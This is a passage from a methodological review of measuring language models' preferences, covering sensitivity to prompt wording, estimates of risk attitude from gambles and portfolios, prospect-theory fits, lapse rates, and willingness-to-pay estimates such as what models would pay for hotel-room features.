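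Treating each edit separately gives 11 changes and 2¹¹ = 2,048 prompts. For Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 27B, the ten edits received more total credit than the price change on half of the 16 versions of the flight question. For two Gemma 4 models, the price change received more on three quarters of the versions. These totals ignore the signs of the credits, so they overstate the wording's net effect. In the example above, the ten credits at the original price add up to 1.16 without signs and 0.50 with them.

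The Shapley value is an average, so it can also hide a reversal in an edit's effect. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit but lowered them by 0.38 when it was the last of ten, and its Shapley value was −0.08. Mohammadi therefore reports each edit's Shapley value together with its effect when made alone and the effect of removing it from the fully edited prompt.

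The same problem affected a test of framing. Writing "only $200" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53% in the original wording. Mohammadi then added "only" to all 1,024 combinations of the ten edits. The word raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. A researcher who tested a single wording could have reported a framing effect in either direction.

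A second version of the method divides the credit among the words of a single prompt. The two prices and two travel times received 11.2% of the credit for Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question. All four models still chose a flight with a probability above 90% whenever it was better on one attribute and no worse on the other, so the low share does not mean that Muse Glimmer ignored the flights. The share also depends heavily on how the researcher divides the prompt. For Qwen, the median share was 19.1% with every word separate and 64.7% with all the surrounding words pooled into one unit. The experiment with whole edits is easier to interpret because every prompt is a question that somebody might ask.

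Personas produced some of the largest changes. "You are a consumer" lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 92% to 56%, although this persona contains no information about the consumer's tastes. This suggests that even a bland persona needs its own control condition. Describing the consumer as budget-conscious raised the probability to almost 100%, as would be expected.

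### Ratings, free text and structured answers

Huang's ratings were much steadier than the yes/no answers. Each model rated an action and its alternative on several scales and in several wordings. After a correction for sampling noise, the stance on a dilemma varied between these forms with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1. That is small compared with the range of stances across dilemmas, which covered at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 points. This range matters because a model can look consistent by giving everything a middling score, as NVIDIA's small Nemotron model did on nearly every dilemma.

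For the median configuration, 90.2% of the variation between forms came from the forms themselves and the rest from sampling noise. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" accounted for 44.6% of the variation due to form, while changing the range of the scale accounted for only 2–3%. Part of the variation from word choice may be a sensible response to different questions, since an act can be acceptable without being something a person should do.

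Free-text answers and ratings gave similar rankings of the dilemmas. Huang asked the model for a course of action in its own words, and had two other models record which side each answer took. When both thought an answer took a side, they never disagreed about which one. Across 21 configurations, the median correlation between the free-text answers and the ratings was 0.87.

Changing the format can also change several other things. In another experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between tasks ranging from writing a short poem to designing a lethal virus. The experimenter used five templates for every comparison and two response formats, free text and structured output that had to name an option. With "do nothing" fixed at zero, the fitted utility of every task had the same sign in both formats and for both models. The sizes of the utilities differed, in some cases by more than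 sampling error could explain.

The cause of this difference is unclear, because free text also let the models reason first and refuse. Both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left little data on those tasks. A third format that required written reasoning and then a choice would help separate these explanations. Pooling the five templates made the results less dependent on any one of them, but the pooled utilities do not show how much the templates disagreed.

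In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) tests models on issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power, using a five-point scale with opposing stances at its ends. Neither stance naturally comes first, so Nikolaev presents them in both orders. A model with a settled view should give mirrored answers, such as a 2 in one order and a 4 in the other. The models rarely chose the neutral midpoint and were often incoherent, but they agreed closely with each other when they did take a stance. Choosing a side is therefore poor evidence that a model has a settled view. Agreement between models is more informative, provided that it survives the reversal, because models with the same position bias would also agree.

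### How many wordings to use and what to report

Researchers should list equivalent wordings of a question before collecting any answers, and separately analyse changes that alter the question. This guards against what Mohammadi calls prompt hacking, or choosing a wording for the result it gives. Chawla and colleagues provide a workable template, with four wordings of every comparison, both option orders, random labels and repeated samples of each combination. If there are too many combinations to run, testing a random selection is better than changing one detail at a time, because the effect of one edit depends on the others.

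Extra wordings usually improve an estimate more than extra repeats do. With K wordings and n answers to each, the standard error of the average is:

SE = √( W²/K + S²/(K × n) )

Suppose a model chooses a gamble 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between wordings and 43 points between single answers to the same wording. An estimate of that average from 200 answers to one wording has a standard error of about 15 points, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Spreading the 200 answers evenly over ten wordings reduces the standard error to about 5.6 points.

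To estimate W, the researcher computes the share of answers that choose the gamble under each wording, then subtracts the sampling variance from the variance of these shares. If the ten shares have a standard deviation of 18 points and sampling 20 answers per wording produces 9.6 points of noise, the estimate of W is √(18² − 9.6²), or about 15 points. Ten wordings give only a rough estimate, and they cover only the kinds of variation that the researcher included.

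The number of wordings needed depends on the model. Huang calculated how reliably a single form of the rating question ranks the dilemmas. In the July data, this reliability was at least 0.77 for the leading models, but 0.42 for the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without reasoning. By the standard Spearman-Brown formula, K forms have a reliability of:

K × G / (1 + (K − 1) × G)

where G is the reliability of one form. Reaching 0.9 would take three forms when G is 0.77 and 13 when it is 0.42. A pilot with about ten wordings is a reasonable way to find out which case applies. These figures concern the ranking of dilemmas, and estimating a choice rate accurately may take more.

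Each wording should count equally in the average, after correction for option order. A report could then read: "The model chose the gamble 70% of the time, with a standard deviation of 15 points between wordings, and chose it more than half the time in nine of ten wordings." The report should give sampling error separately from the variation between wordings. If the two are combined, a reader cannot tell a model that is undecided in every wording from one that always takes the gamble in half the wordings and never in the rest.

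To compare two conditions, such as a low and a high price, researchers should use the same wordings in both and calculate the difference within each wording. The order of the runs also matters, because a model can change while its name stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse two of Huang's dilemmas between one round of data collection and the next. Mixing the wordings throughout the run keeps such a change from being mistaken for an effect of wording. Researchers should also record how much the model reasoned, because it may not reason even when reasoning is turned on. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

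## Estimating risk attitudes from choices between gambles

A single choice between gambles shows only whether a model's risk aversion is above or below a threshold. To estimate its risk attitude as a number, researchers vary the gambles, record where the model's choices change and fit a utility curve to the answers. The estimate depends on which gambles they use, which curve they assume and how they treat inconsistent answers.

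### Price lists, single pairs and portfolios

The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known price list in 2002. In each of its ten rows, option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60 and option B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. Both options have the same chance of the higher payoff, which rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. The table shows six of the rows and which option the risk-neutral and square-root choosers pick in each.

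| Chance of the higher payoff | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Risk-neutral | Square-root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | A | A |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | A | A |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | B | A |
| 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | B | A |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | B | B |
| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | B | B |

The score is the number of A answers, which is four for the risk-neutral chooser and six for the square-root chooser. The last row checks comprehension, since B is then certain to pay more than A.

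Because B is always the riskier option, a model that answers A to everything scores ten and looks extremely risk-averse. Swapping the options exposes this, as it does in any forced choice. Random answers are harder to notice because they average five A's, which looks like mild risk aversion. A model may also have learned where people usually switch, since the original dollar amounts appear in many papers. It matters too whether the model sees the rows together, as in the price lists that Abels and colleagues used, or one at a time. A model that sees the whole list can make its answers look consistent by switching exactly once.

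Separate pairs of lotteries let the researcher vary the amounts, probabilities and labels freely, but the choices depend more on the model's arithmetic. A model that always calculates the average payoffs and picks the lottery with the higher one looks risk-neutral, while a model that multiplies badly looks erratic or biased. Pairs with equal averages but different spreads help, because comparing the averages gives no reason to choose either lottery.

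Describing investments by their expected return and standard deviation removes the multiplication, but it can instead prompt a model to recall the rules finance textbooks teach for ranking investments, such as dividing the return by the standard deviation. By that rule, a 6% return with a 10% standard deviation beats a 10% return with a 30% standard deviation. A model that applies the rule will look cautious on this pair whatever its attitude to risk.

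### From portfolio choices to a risk parameter

Buchanan and Foster used the portfolio design with twelve models, seven of them open-weight. Their prompt offers two options for "your annual financial portfolio" and ends with "I choose Option". Returns range from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The assumed utility is:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. The expression in brackets, R for short, is the expected squared return. V is therefore the expected utility of a chooser whose utility from a return of x is x − βx². If β is zero, only the expected return matters, and a positive β means risk aversion.

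For a pair of portfolios, the fitted equation is:

logit gap = κ × (difference in μ − β × difference in R)

The number κ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to utility. For open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster corrected the logit gaps for option order and regressed them on the differences in μ and R. The slope on μ is κ and the slope on R is −κβ, so β is minus the slope on R divided by the slope on μ. For closed models, they sampled 20 answers to each presentation of 400 pairs and found the values of κ and β that made the observed answers most probable. They excluded pairs in which one portfolio has a higher return and a lower risk from both estimates, because every risk-averse chooser would pick that portfolio.

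All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. In separate tests, all twelve always favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. Their choices rarely formed cycles, although Claude 4.5 Haiku's did in about 14% of the triplets where a cycle was possible.

### Risk attitude and choice noise

Suppose one portfolio has a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, and another has a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation. R is 30² + 10² = 1,000 for the first and 10² + 6² = 136 for the second. The riskier portfolio has a return 4 points higher and an R 864 higher, so a chooser is indifferent between the two when β is 4/864, or about 0.0046.

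Qwen 3 8B is below this threshold. Its utility gap is 4 − 0.0031 × 864, or about 1.32 in favour of the riskier portfolio. Multiplying by its κ of 0.311 gives a logit gap of 0.41, so the fitted equation predicts that it takes the riskier portfolio about 60% of the time. Ministral 3 8B is well above the threshold, with a utility gap of about 5.85 in favour of the safer portfolio. But its κ is only 0.098, so the equation predicts that it takes the safer portfolio 64% of the time. With Qwen's κ, it would do so 86% of the time.

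| Model | β | κ | Predicted share choosing the safer portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.249 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | 54% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | 64% |

Gemma 2 chooses the safer portfolio most often in this table, although two of the other models are more risk-averse. The share of safe choices depends on how consistently a model answers as well as on the direction and size of its preference, so ranking models by this share can give the wrong order of risk aversion. Changing the temperature would also change these shares, but not β, because it scales both slopes equally.

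### What the assumed utility builds in

The curve x − βx² peaks at a return of 1/(2β) and then falls. Ministral's peak is 44%, so any higher return has a lower fitted utility. If returns are normally distributed, the riskier portfolio in the example would return more than 44% in about one year in eight. The curve is therefore better read as a summary of choices within the tested range than as a description of how Ministral values money. It also doesn't account for skewness, so two portfolios with the same mean and standard deviation get the same expected utility, even if one has a small chance of a large gain and the other has a small chance of a large loss.

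Buchanan and Foster selected the pairs for estimation so that return and risk varied widely and independently. The fitted equation explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logits on those pairs, but only 48% to 71% on random pairs. The estimates of β differed by no more than 12% between the two sets, but κ was 7% to 47% higher on the random pairs for all seven models. The equation assumes a constant κ, but the logits seem to respond less to each unit of utility when the options are far apart.

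Wording had a larger effect on β, including for Ministral and Llama 3.1 8B, the two most risk-averse models under the main wording. Ministral's estimate fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 when the prompt used either a compact table or a more neutral sentence, and at that value the choice in the example above is close to 50/50. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 in the compact table, which is almost risk-neutral. The estimate stayed positive for every open-weight model in all three wordings, which is good evidence that the models lean towards caution on portfolio questions, but the changes with wording leave little basis for ranking them. Reasoning before the answer had no consistent effect either. It lowered β by over 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, and raised it by about a quarter for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B.

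To check the estimator, Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if β were 0.0001 and another as if it were 0.0045. On pairs absent from the training data, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by the published standard errors, each estimate is more than three standard errors from its target. These differences are too small to matter in practice. The test shows that the method can recover a risk attitude from a model that follows the assumed curve, but it does not show that ordinary models follow that curve.

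### Adding a third option

Suppose the menu also includes a portfolio with a 4% return and a 35% standard deviation, which is worse on both counts than either of the others. In the random utility model, this addition should not change the odds between the first two options, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster scored it with an index:

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

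D is the change in the log-odds between the original two options. The index is 1 if nothing changes. It ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in log-odds, enough to turn a 60% preference into 96% or 9%, depending on its direction.

This index has the same weakness as the reflexivity score for identical options, so the shifts are easier to compare in percentage points of return. Adding the option affects Gemma 4's choices about as much as a 1.8-point change in return, and Llama 3.1 8B's about as much as a 4-point change. Llama scores better on the index mostly because it responds less strongly to everything on the menu. For both models, a risk attitude estimated from pairs may not predict choices from a longer list.

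### Described and sampled gambles

People often choose differently when they learn about a gamble from its past results instead of reading the odds. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested whether language models also do this by giving 20 models three pairs of gambles, each pair in a gain and a loss version.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Higher average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
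| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | A |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | A |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | B |

In the described condition, the prompt stated the amounts and probabilities. In the history condition, it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from each gamble. Ge and colleagues designed the pairs to resemble classic problems without duplicating them, so that models would be less likely to recall an answer. However, a model could easily recognise the first pair, which is a well-known problem from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (2,500 at 33% against 2,400 at 34%) with both amounts divided by 25.

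The main commercial models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who always takes the higher average payoff. For the conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. Conversational models also responded much more to option order and to whether the prompt described gains or losses. No commercial model closely resembled the 360 human participants, with the highest correlation between model and human choices at 0.42.

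Open-weight models provide some evidence about the cause. Variants trained for mathematical reasoning picked the gamble with the higher average payoff far more often than the corresponding general versions did. The reasoning models may be risk-neutral in a broader sense, or they may have learned to treat gambles as arithmetic problems. Tests that use single pairs of gambles are prone to this confound.

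All the commercial models picked the gamble with the higher average payoff less reliably from histories than from descriptions. The drop was moderate for the commercial reasoning models but large for the commercial conversational models and most of the open-weight reasoning models. People picked it more reliably from histories. Some of the gap may come from the samples. In 20 draws, a prize with a 10% chance fails to appear about 12% of the time, and a model shown only zeros has no reason to choose that gamble. A fair test should therefore compare a model's choice with the averages in the history it was shown, not with the probabilities that generated it. Ge and colleagues found that many models came closer to maximising the average with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the length of the prompt is unlikely to be the cause.

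### Fitting prospect theory

Ge and colleagues also fitted a version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. It values a gain of x at x^a and a loss of x at −(x^a). It then replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

An exponent a below 1 makes the chooser risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses, apart from the effect of the decision weights. If γ is below 1, the chooser overweights small probabilities. Two more parameters, one for gains and one for losses, measure how consistently the chooser picks the option with the higher value. A chooser who maximises the average payoff has a = γ = 1 and high consistency.

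For described gambles, the fit gave GPT-5.1 an exponent of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81, which suggests mild risk aversion over gains and some overweighting of small probabilities. But the published 95% confidence interval for the exponent is 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes 0.87. A second version of the fit gave 1.33 and 1.16, which suggest risk seeking over gains and underweighting of small probabilities. Under the formulas, both sets of values give the same choices, A, A and B, as maximising the average gain. With γ fixed at 1, so does any exponent between about 0.73 and 1.24.

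Three pairs are too few to identify the parameters of a model that always picks the higher average. The histories provided many more combinations of payoffs and frequencies, and in that condition the exponents for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were all between 0.98 and 1.01. The design probably produced the apparent risk aversion and probability distortion in the described condition.

The human estimates have the same problem. One version of the fit gave an exponent of 0.87 and the other 0.04, with the same mean squared error of 0.004. At 0.04, a prize of $5,000 is worth only 1.4% more than one of $3,500. The second version uses a single consistency parameter and adds a multiplier for losses (loss aversion). Since every gamble is either all gains or all losses, this multiplier has the same effect on the predicted choices as a separate consistency parameter for losses. The two versions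 are therefore almost the same model, and the large difference in their exponents shows how little the data constrain the exponent. To measure loss aversion separately from noise, a researcher would need gambles in which a person could either win or lose money.

The published estimates show several signs of poor identification. Ge and colleagues limited most parameters to between 0.01 and 1,000, and many of the consistency estimates sit exactly at a limit. Some confidence intervals have zero width, such as 832 to 832 for DeepSeek-R1's consistency over gains, probably because the fit was insensitive to the exact value. With histories, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an exponent of 48, which would make $100 worth seven times as much as $96. An estimate that extreme means the curve does not describe the choices, so it is not evidence that the model is risk-seeking.

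Low consistency can also have more than one cause. The fitted equations have no term for option order, so they cannot distinguish position-lock from random answers, and position-lock could account for some of the conversational models' low consistency. For people, low consistency may partly reflect differences between individuals, since the fit pools everyone's answers. Ge and colleagues recommend treating the parameters as rough descriptions and relying on the broad contrast between the two groups of models.

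### Separating belief from decision

When the odds are not given, a model may make a bold decision only because it estimated the danger to be low. To separate this estimate from the model's attitude to risk, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, asked six models both to rate the danger from 0 to 100 and to make a decision. The models flew a simulated drone through hidden wind, assigned patients to one of five levels of urgency, and divided money among three assets.

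Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from cautious to bold, and fitted a curve showing how each model's average decision changed with the model's own rating of the danger. The average height of the curve is the model's risk score. A model with a higher score makes bolder decisions at the same rated danger.

The six models ranked in the same order of caution in the triage and investment tasks, from Grok 4 (most cautious) to GPT-5.2 (boldest). In the drone task, Grok 4 became the boldest and the other five kept their order. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement (1.00) across the three tasks after excluding Grok 4. With all six models, the same measure is 0.62, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Grok 4's decisions were also unusually variable. In the triage task, it made its most common decision at a given level of rated danger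 only 66% of the time.

The drone task is the weakest part of the experiment. The model rated the danger after the flight, so a reckless flight with several collisions could have raised the rating. The experiment also measured caution oddly, by comparing how often the model moved up or down with how often it moved right, towards the goal, while the wind was blowing. The wind pushed the drone sideways, so moving up or down could not undo its effect and may often have been a way around a wall.

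The agreement between triage and investment is more persuasive, but it depends on a rating of 60 meaning the same thing for every model. Suppose two models make identical decisions about every patient, but the second rates each patient's risk 20 points higher. The patients it rates at 60 are healthier than those the first model rates at 60, so it treats them as less urgent and gets a bolder score. If it also gives higher ratings to market risk, it will look bolder in the investment task too. A general tendency to give higher ratings could therefore produce the same order in both tasks without any difference in risk attitude. Comparing the models' decisions on identical cases would help to test this explanation.

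### Noise and lapses

Under the softmax rule, mistakes become rare as the gap between two options grows. Some errors do not follow this pattern, for instance when a model misreads the question. Abels and colleagues add a lapse rate ε, the probability that a choice ignores the options' values and is uniformly random. For a single choice between two options, their rule becomes:

P(A) = (1 − ε) × softmax probability of A + ε/2

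Leaving lapses out of the fit can distort the other estimates. Suppose a model has a logit gap of 10 in favour of the better option and lapses 10% of the time. It would almost never choose the worse option without lapses, but with them it does so 5% of the time. Under the softmax rule alone, that rate implies a gap of only 2.9, so a fit that left out lapses and relied on questions like this would underestimate κ by a factor of more than three.

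Questions with an obviously better option are useful for estimating lapses because ordinary noise should have almost no effect on them. If a model picks the worse option 5% of the time, ε is about 10%, since half of the random choices are correct. This calculation requires the raw error rates, but Buchanan and Foster's dominance test records only whether the better portfolio was the more likely choice, so a closed model could pass it perfectly and still lapse often. Repeating questions also helps, and Abels and colleagues collected ten responses to each of 100 scenarios per game for this purpose.

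Their equations assume that the value of money is proportional to its amount, so they do not estimate a risk attitude. This could affect their other estimates. In one of their games, both players may lose money at random if they contribute too little, and contributions also benefit the environment. A risk-averse model might contribute to avoid the loss, but its caution would be counted as something else, such as concern for the environment. All three models they tested had higher estimated concern for the environment in this game than in one about a shared resource. Risk aversion is one possible explanation. Testing it would require a utility function that allows for curvature in money.

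## Stated valuations and willingness to pay

Researchers get prices from language models by asking for a number, inferring one from choices between options at different prices, or calculating an exchange rate from utilities fitted to forced choices.

A stated number measures a preference only if the model reports the amount at which it would be indifferent, rather than an average payoff, a typical market price or an opening offer. Inferring valuations from choices requires assuming that the model prefers to pay less, and usually that each feature of an option adds the same utility regardless of the other features. Calculating an exchange rate from fitted utilities requires assuming that the distances between outcomes on the utility scale are meaningful, not just their order, and some versions also require a meaningful zero.

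### Similar questions with different correct answers

Suppose the square-root chooser's utility depends on total wealth. The chooser has $100 and may buy a 50% chance of $100. After paying a price b, they end up with either $200 − b or $100 − b, so the highest price worth paying solves:

0.5 × √(200 − b) + 0.5 × √(100 − b) = √100

The answer is $43.75, since the two square roots are then 12.5 and 7.5, which average 10. If the chooser already owns the gamble along with the $100, the lowest acceptable selling price s solves a different equation:

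√(100 + s) = 0.5 × √200 + 0.5 × √100

This gives $45.71. With no other wealth, the certainty equivalent is $25, as before. One utility function produces all three numbers, so a model that gave them in answer to three prompts would be consistent. A risk-neutral chooser would answer $50 each time, so someone writing the prompts could easily overlook the differences between them.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) describes its valuation question as a certainty equivalent, but the prompt gives the model $100 in capital and asks for the most it would pay to take part, which is a buying price. Both quantities are below the average payoff for a risk-averse chooser, so confusing them preserves the sign of the risk attitude but may change its size. If a researcher treated $43.75 as the certainty equivalent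 of somebody with no other wealth and fitted a power curve, the exponent would be about 0.84 instead of the true 0.5.

### Asking for a number

Stated prices tend to be round. *LLM-SAA* (2026) compares willingness to pay generated by a language model with real buyers' answers, and both cluster at multiples of five. In the example above, a chooser who rounds to the nearest $5 would give $45 as both the buying and the selling price, hiding the difference between them. Repeating the question doesn't help if the model rounds the same way every time. A few forced choices at amounts such as $44 can narrow the answer down.

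Some models give every item the same number. For example, nearly all of Claude's and Gemini's scored answers to Hung's exchange-rate questions were zero. A zero could mean that the item is worthless to the model, that the model objects to the trade, or that it considers itself to have no money. Including an item with an obvious value, such as a voucher for $50 in cash, helps to interpret such answers, because a model that prices the voucher at zero isn't reporting valuations at all.

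Anchoring is a shift in a valuation toward a number that happens to be in the prompt. It is hard to test because many numbers in a prompt are relevant to the valuation. Raising the capital in Zhu and colleagues' prompt from $100 to $1,000 should raise the square-root chooser's buying price from $43.75 to $49.37, so only a larger change would suggest anchoring. A cleaner test uses a number that carries no information about the gamble or the chooser, such as a reference code.

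The words "minimum" and "maximum" may also matter. People usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for this by asking for a lowest selling price and a highest buying price for the same asset, on an 11-point percentage scale. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks for dollar prices of ordinary consumer goods and reports that every model tested gave selling prices below its buying prices, the opposite of the human pattern. Wealth cannot easily explain this, because owning the object makes the seller richer and should raise the selling price, as it does for the square-root chooser. The word "minimum" may instead prompt low numbers and "maximum" high ones. Asking for "the price at which you would not mind either way" in both roles would test that.

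Losses cause a further confusion, because a sure loss of $40 is a larger amount than a sure loss of $30 but a worse outcome. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given lists of sure amounts to accept or reject, often misread the size of certainty equivalents when a gamble had a negative average payoff. The lists were also imprecise for large gambles, because each amount was a fixed multiple of the one before, so the gaps widened as the amounts grew.

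### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism

To get people to state honest valuations, economists attach a consequence to the answer. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants received $15 and bid for premium access to the language model they preferred. The bidding used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, in which a random draw sets the price, and participants kept whatever they did not spend.

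A chooser does best by bidding its true value, because the bid determines only whether it buys, not the price. Suppose a risk-neutral chooser values a gamble at $50 and the price is drawn uniformly from $0 to $100. Bidding $60 instead of $50 changes the result only if the price falls between $50 and $60, when the chooser pays more than the gamble is worth to it. Bidding $40 changes the result only if the price falls between $40 and $50, when the chooser misses the chance to buy the gamble for less than it is worth.

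However, the incentive is weak. A bid that is wrong by $10 changes the outcome one time in ten and then loses $5 on average, so the expected loss is 50 cents. *Artificial Aesthetics* also goes too far in describing truthful bidding as the best strategy whether or not people maximise expected utility. The random price turns every bid into a gamble, and someone who doesn't follow expected utility theory may prefer the gamble that a false bid creates. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites work that disputes the incentive even for riskless goods, and other work on inexperienced participants who misunderstand the procedure.

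The difficulty is more basic for a language model. Unlike a person, a model that answers a prompt keeps neither the gamble nor the unspent money, and nothing later in its run depends on the balance. Describing the mechanism in the prompt therefore attaches no consequence to the answer. The description could still change the answer, because a model that recognises the procedure may recall the textbook advice to bid one's true value. It then has to produce that value, and the obvious way is to calculate the gamble's average payoff.

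The mechanism does have one use with models, as a test for anchoring. The range of possible prices should not affect a truthful bid, so a researcher can draw prices from $0 to $100 in one prompt and from $0 to $500 in another. If the bids rise with the range, the model is anchoring on it.

Many valuations that people give are hypothetical too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 participants for the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to chat models they had just used. They also had GPT-4o play each participant in a copy of the experiment, so its prices are predictions of what someone else would pay. Across all the experiment's judgements, the simulated users recovered the overall ranking of the chat models but predicted individuals' judgements far less well than the participants' own consistency would allow.

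### Inferring a price from choices

A researcher can avoid asking for a number by varying the prices of the options and watching what the model chooses. The usual statistical tool is the multinomial logit, which for two options is the softmax rule with a utility built from the options' features. Each feature has a coefficient, and so does the price. Willingness to pay for a feature is:

WTP = −(coefficient of the feature) / (coefficient of the price)

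Suppose a harbour view has a coefficient of 0.8 and each dollar of price has a coefficient of −0.02. The view adds 0.8 to a room's utility and a $40 surcharge subtracts 0.8, so the model's willingness to pay for the view is $40. As with the risk parameter β, choice noise cancels out of the ratio of the two coefficients, so coefficients of 0.4 and −0.01 also give $40.

The weakness is the denominator. With the view's coefficient fixed at 0.8, the estimate depends on the price coefficient as follows:

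| Price coefficient | Willingness to pay for the view |
|---|---|
| −0.02 | $40 |
| −0.01 | $80 |
| −0.002 | $400 |
| −0.0002 | $4,000 |
| +0.002 | −$400 |

A model that hardly reacts to price appears to value every feature very highly, and a slight preference for higher prices makes attractive features appear to have negative value. Mohammadi reports a willingness-to-pay ratio only if the price coefficient is negative and at least two standard errors from zero. This is a sensible minimum, but it still allows very imprecise estimates. A coefficient of −0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 just passes, and its 95% confidence interval is consistent with any willingness to pay from about $20 to $2,000.

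*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) applies the same idea to one inconvenience at a time. Six models decided whether a user should accept between €0.10 and €1,000 for inconveniences such as walking some distance or bearing some pain, and a fitted logistic curve gave the payment each model would accept half the time. Mixtral turned down €1,000 for a 10-kilometre walk. When a model refuses every amount offered, the data give only a lower limit on the price, even if the fitted curve produces a specific number. Most of the models also rejected or undervalued money that came with no inconvenience. These offers may have looked as if they had a catch. Whatever the reason, a curve that assumes acceptance falls smoothly as the inconvenience grows will fit such answers badly.

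### What models would pay for a hotel room

The most detailed application to date is the travel-assistant experiment in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026). They told each model that a user relied on it for all decisions, and had it choose between two hotel rooms in each of 240 dilemmas. The rooms varied in six features and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. The features and the human figures came from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues of what guests would pay at a hotel in Hong Kong. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures for comparison, not as correct answers.

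The table gives willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars, first with the rooms in their original order and then with the order swapped.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
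| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models valued the view less than people did, and valued club access and cancellation much more. Gemini's estimates were the most stable, and the fitted equation also described its choices best. Llama's value of HK$1,874 for the club is an extrapolation, because no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600. Four smaller models gave no usable results, for reasons that included always choosing the first room and appearing to prefer higher prices.

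Descriptions had a large effect. When the prompt didn't explain that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, the average value of club access fell by about half for all three models. A longer description of the view roughly doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the others. Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this. Some of the change is reasonable, though, because the longer description mentioned sunsets over the water and the boats of famous people, and a club with a free breakfast is worth more than one without. Padding the description with words that add no benefit would isolate the effect of length.

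Information about the user changed the estimates much more. When shown three past decisions in which the user chose the more expensive room, Llama valued club access at 6.4 times the original figure, GPT-4o at 8.5 times and Gemini at 10 times. Three choices of the cheaper room generally lowered the values. A single such choice lowered them for Llama and Gemini but raised most of them for GPT-4o.

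The two personas show how the method fails. When the user was a student travelling "as budget-friendly as possible", Gemini always chose the cheaper room, which left no trade-off to estimate. Llama and GPT-4o did so in more than 95% of dilemmas, so at most a dozen choices went against price, and the fit produced odd estimates, such as Llama being willing to pay HK$190 to avoid the club. When the user was on a business trip with the company paying for everything, willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini, compared with HK$513 for human business travellers.

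Gemini's figure is absurd as a price but makes sense given the prompt, because a traveller whose company pays for everything has little reason to care what the room costs. The price coefficient should therefore be close to zero, which makes willingness to pay, a ratio with that coefficient as its denominator, very large. When the business persona was combined with three expensive past choices, Gemini's price coefficient turned positive, and Reusens and colleagues rightly declined to report a willingness to pay. In such cases, the coefficients are more informative than their ratio.

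### Testing valuations against comparisons

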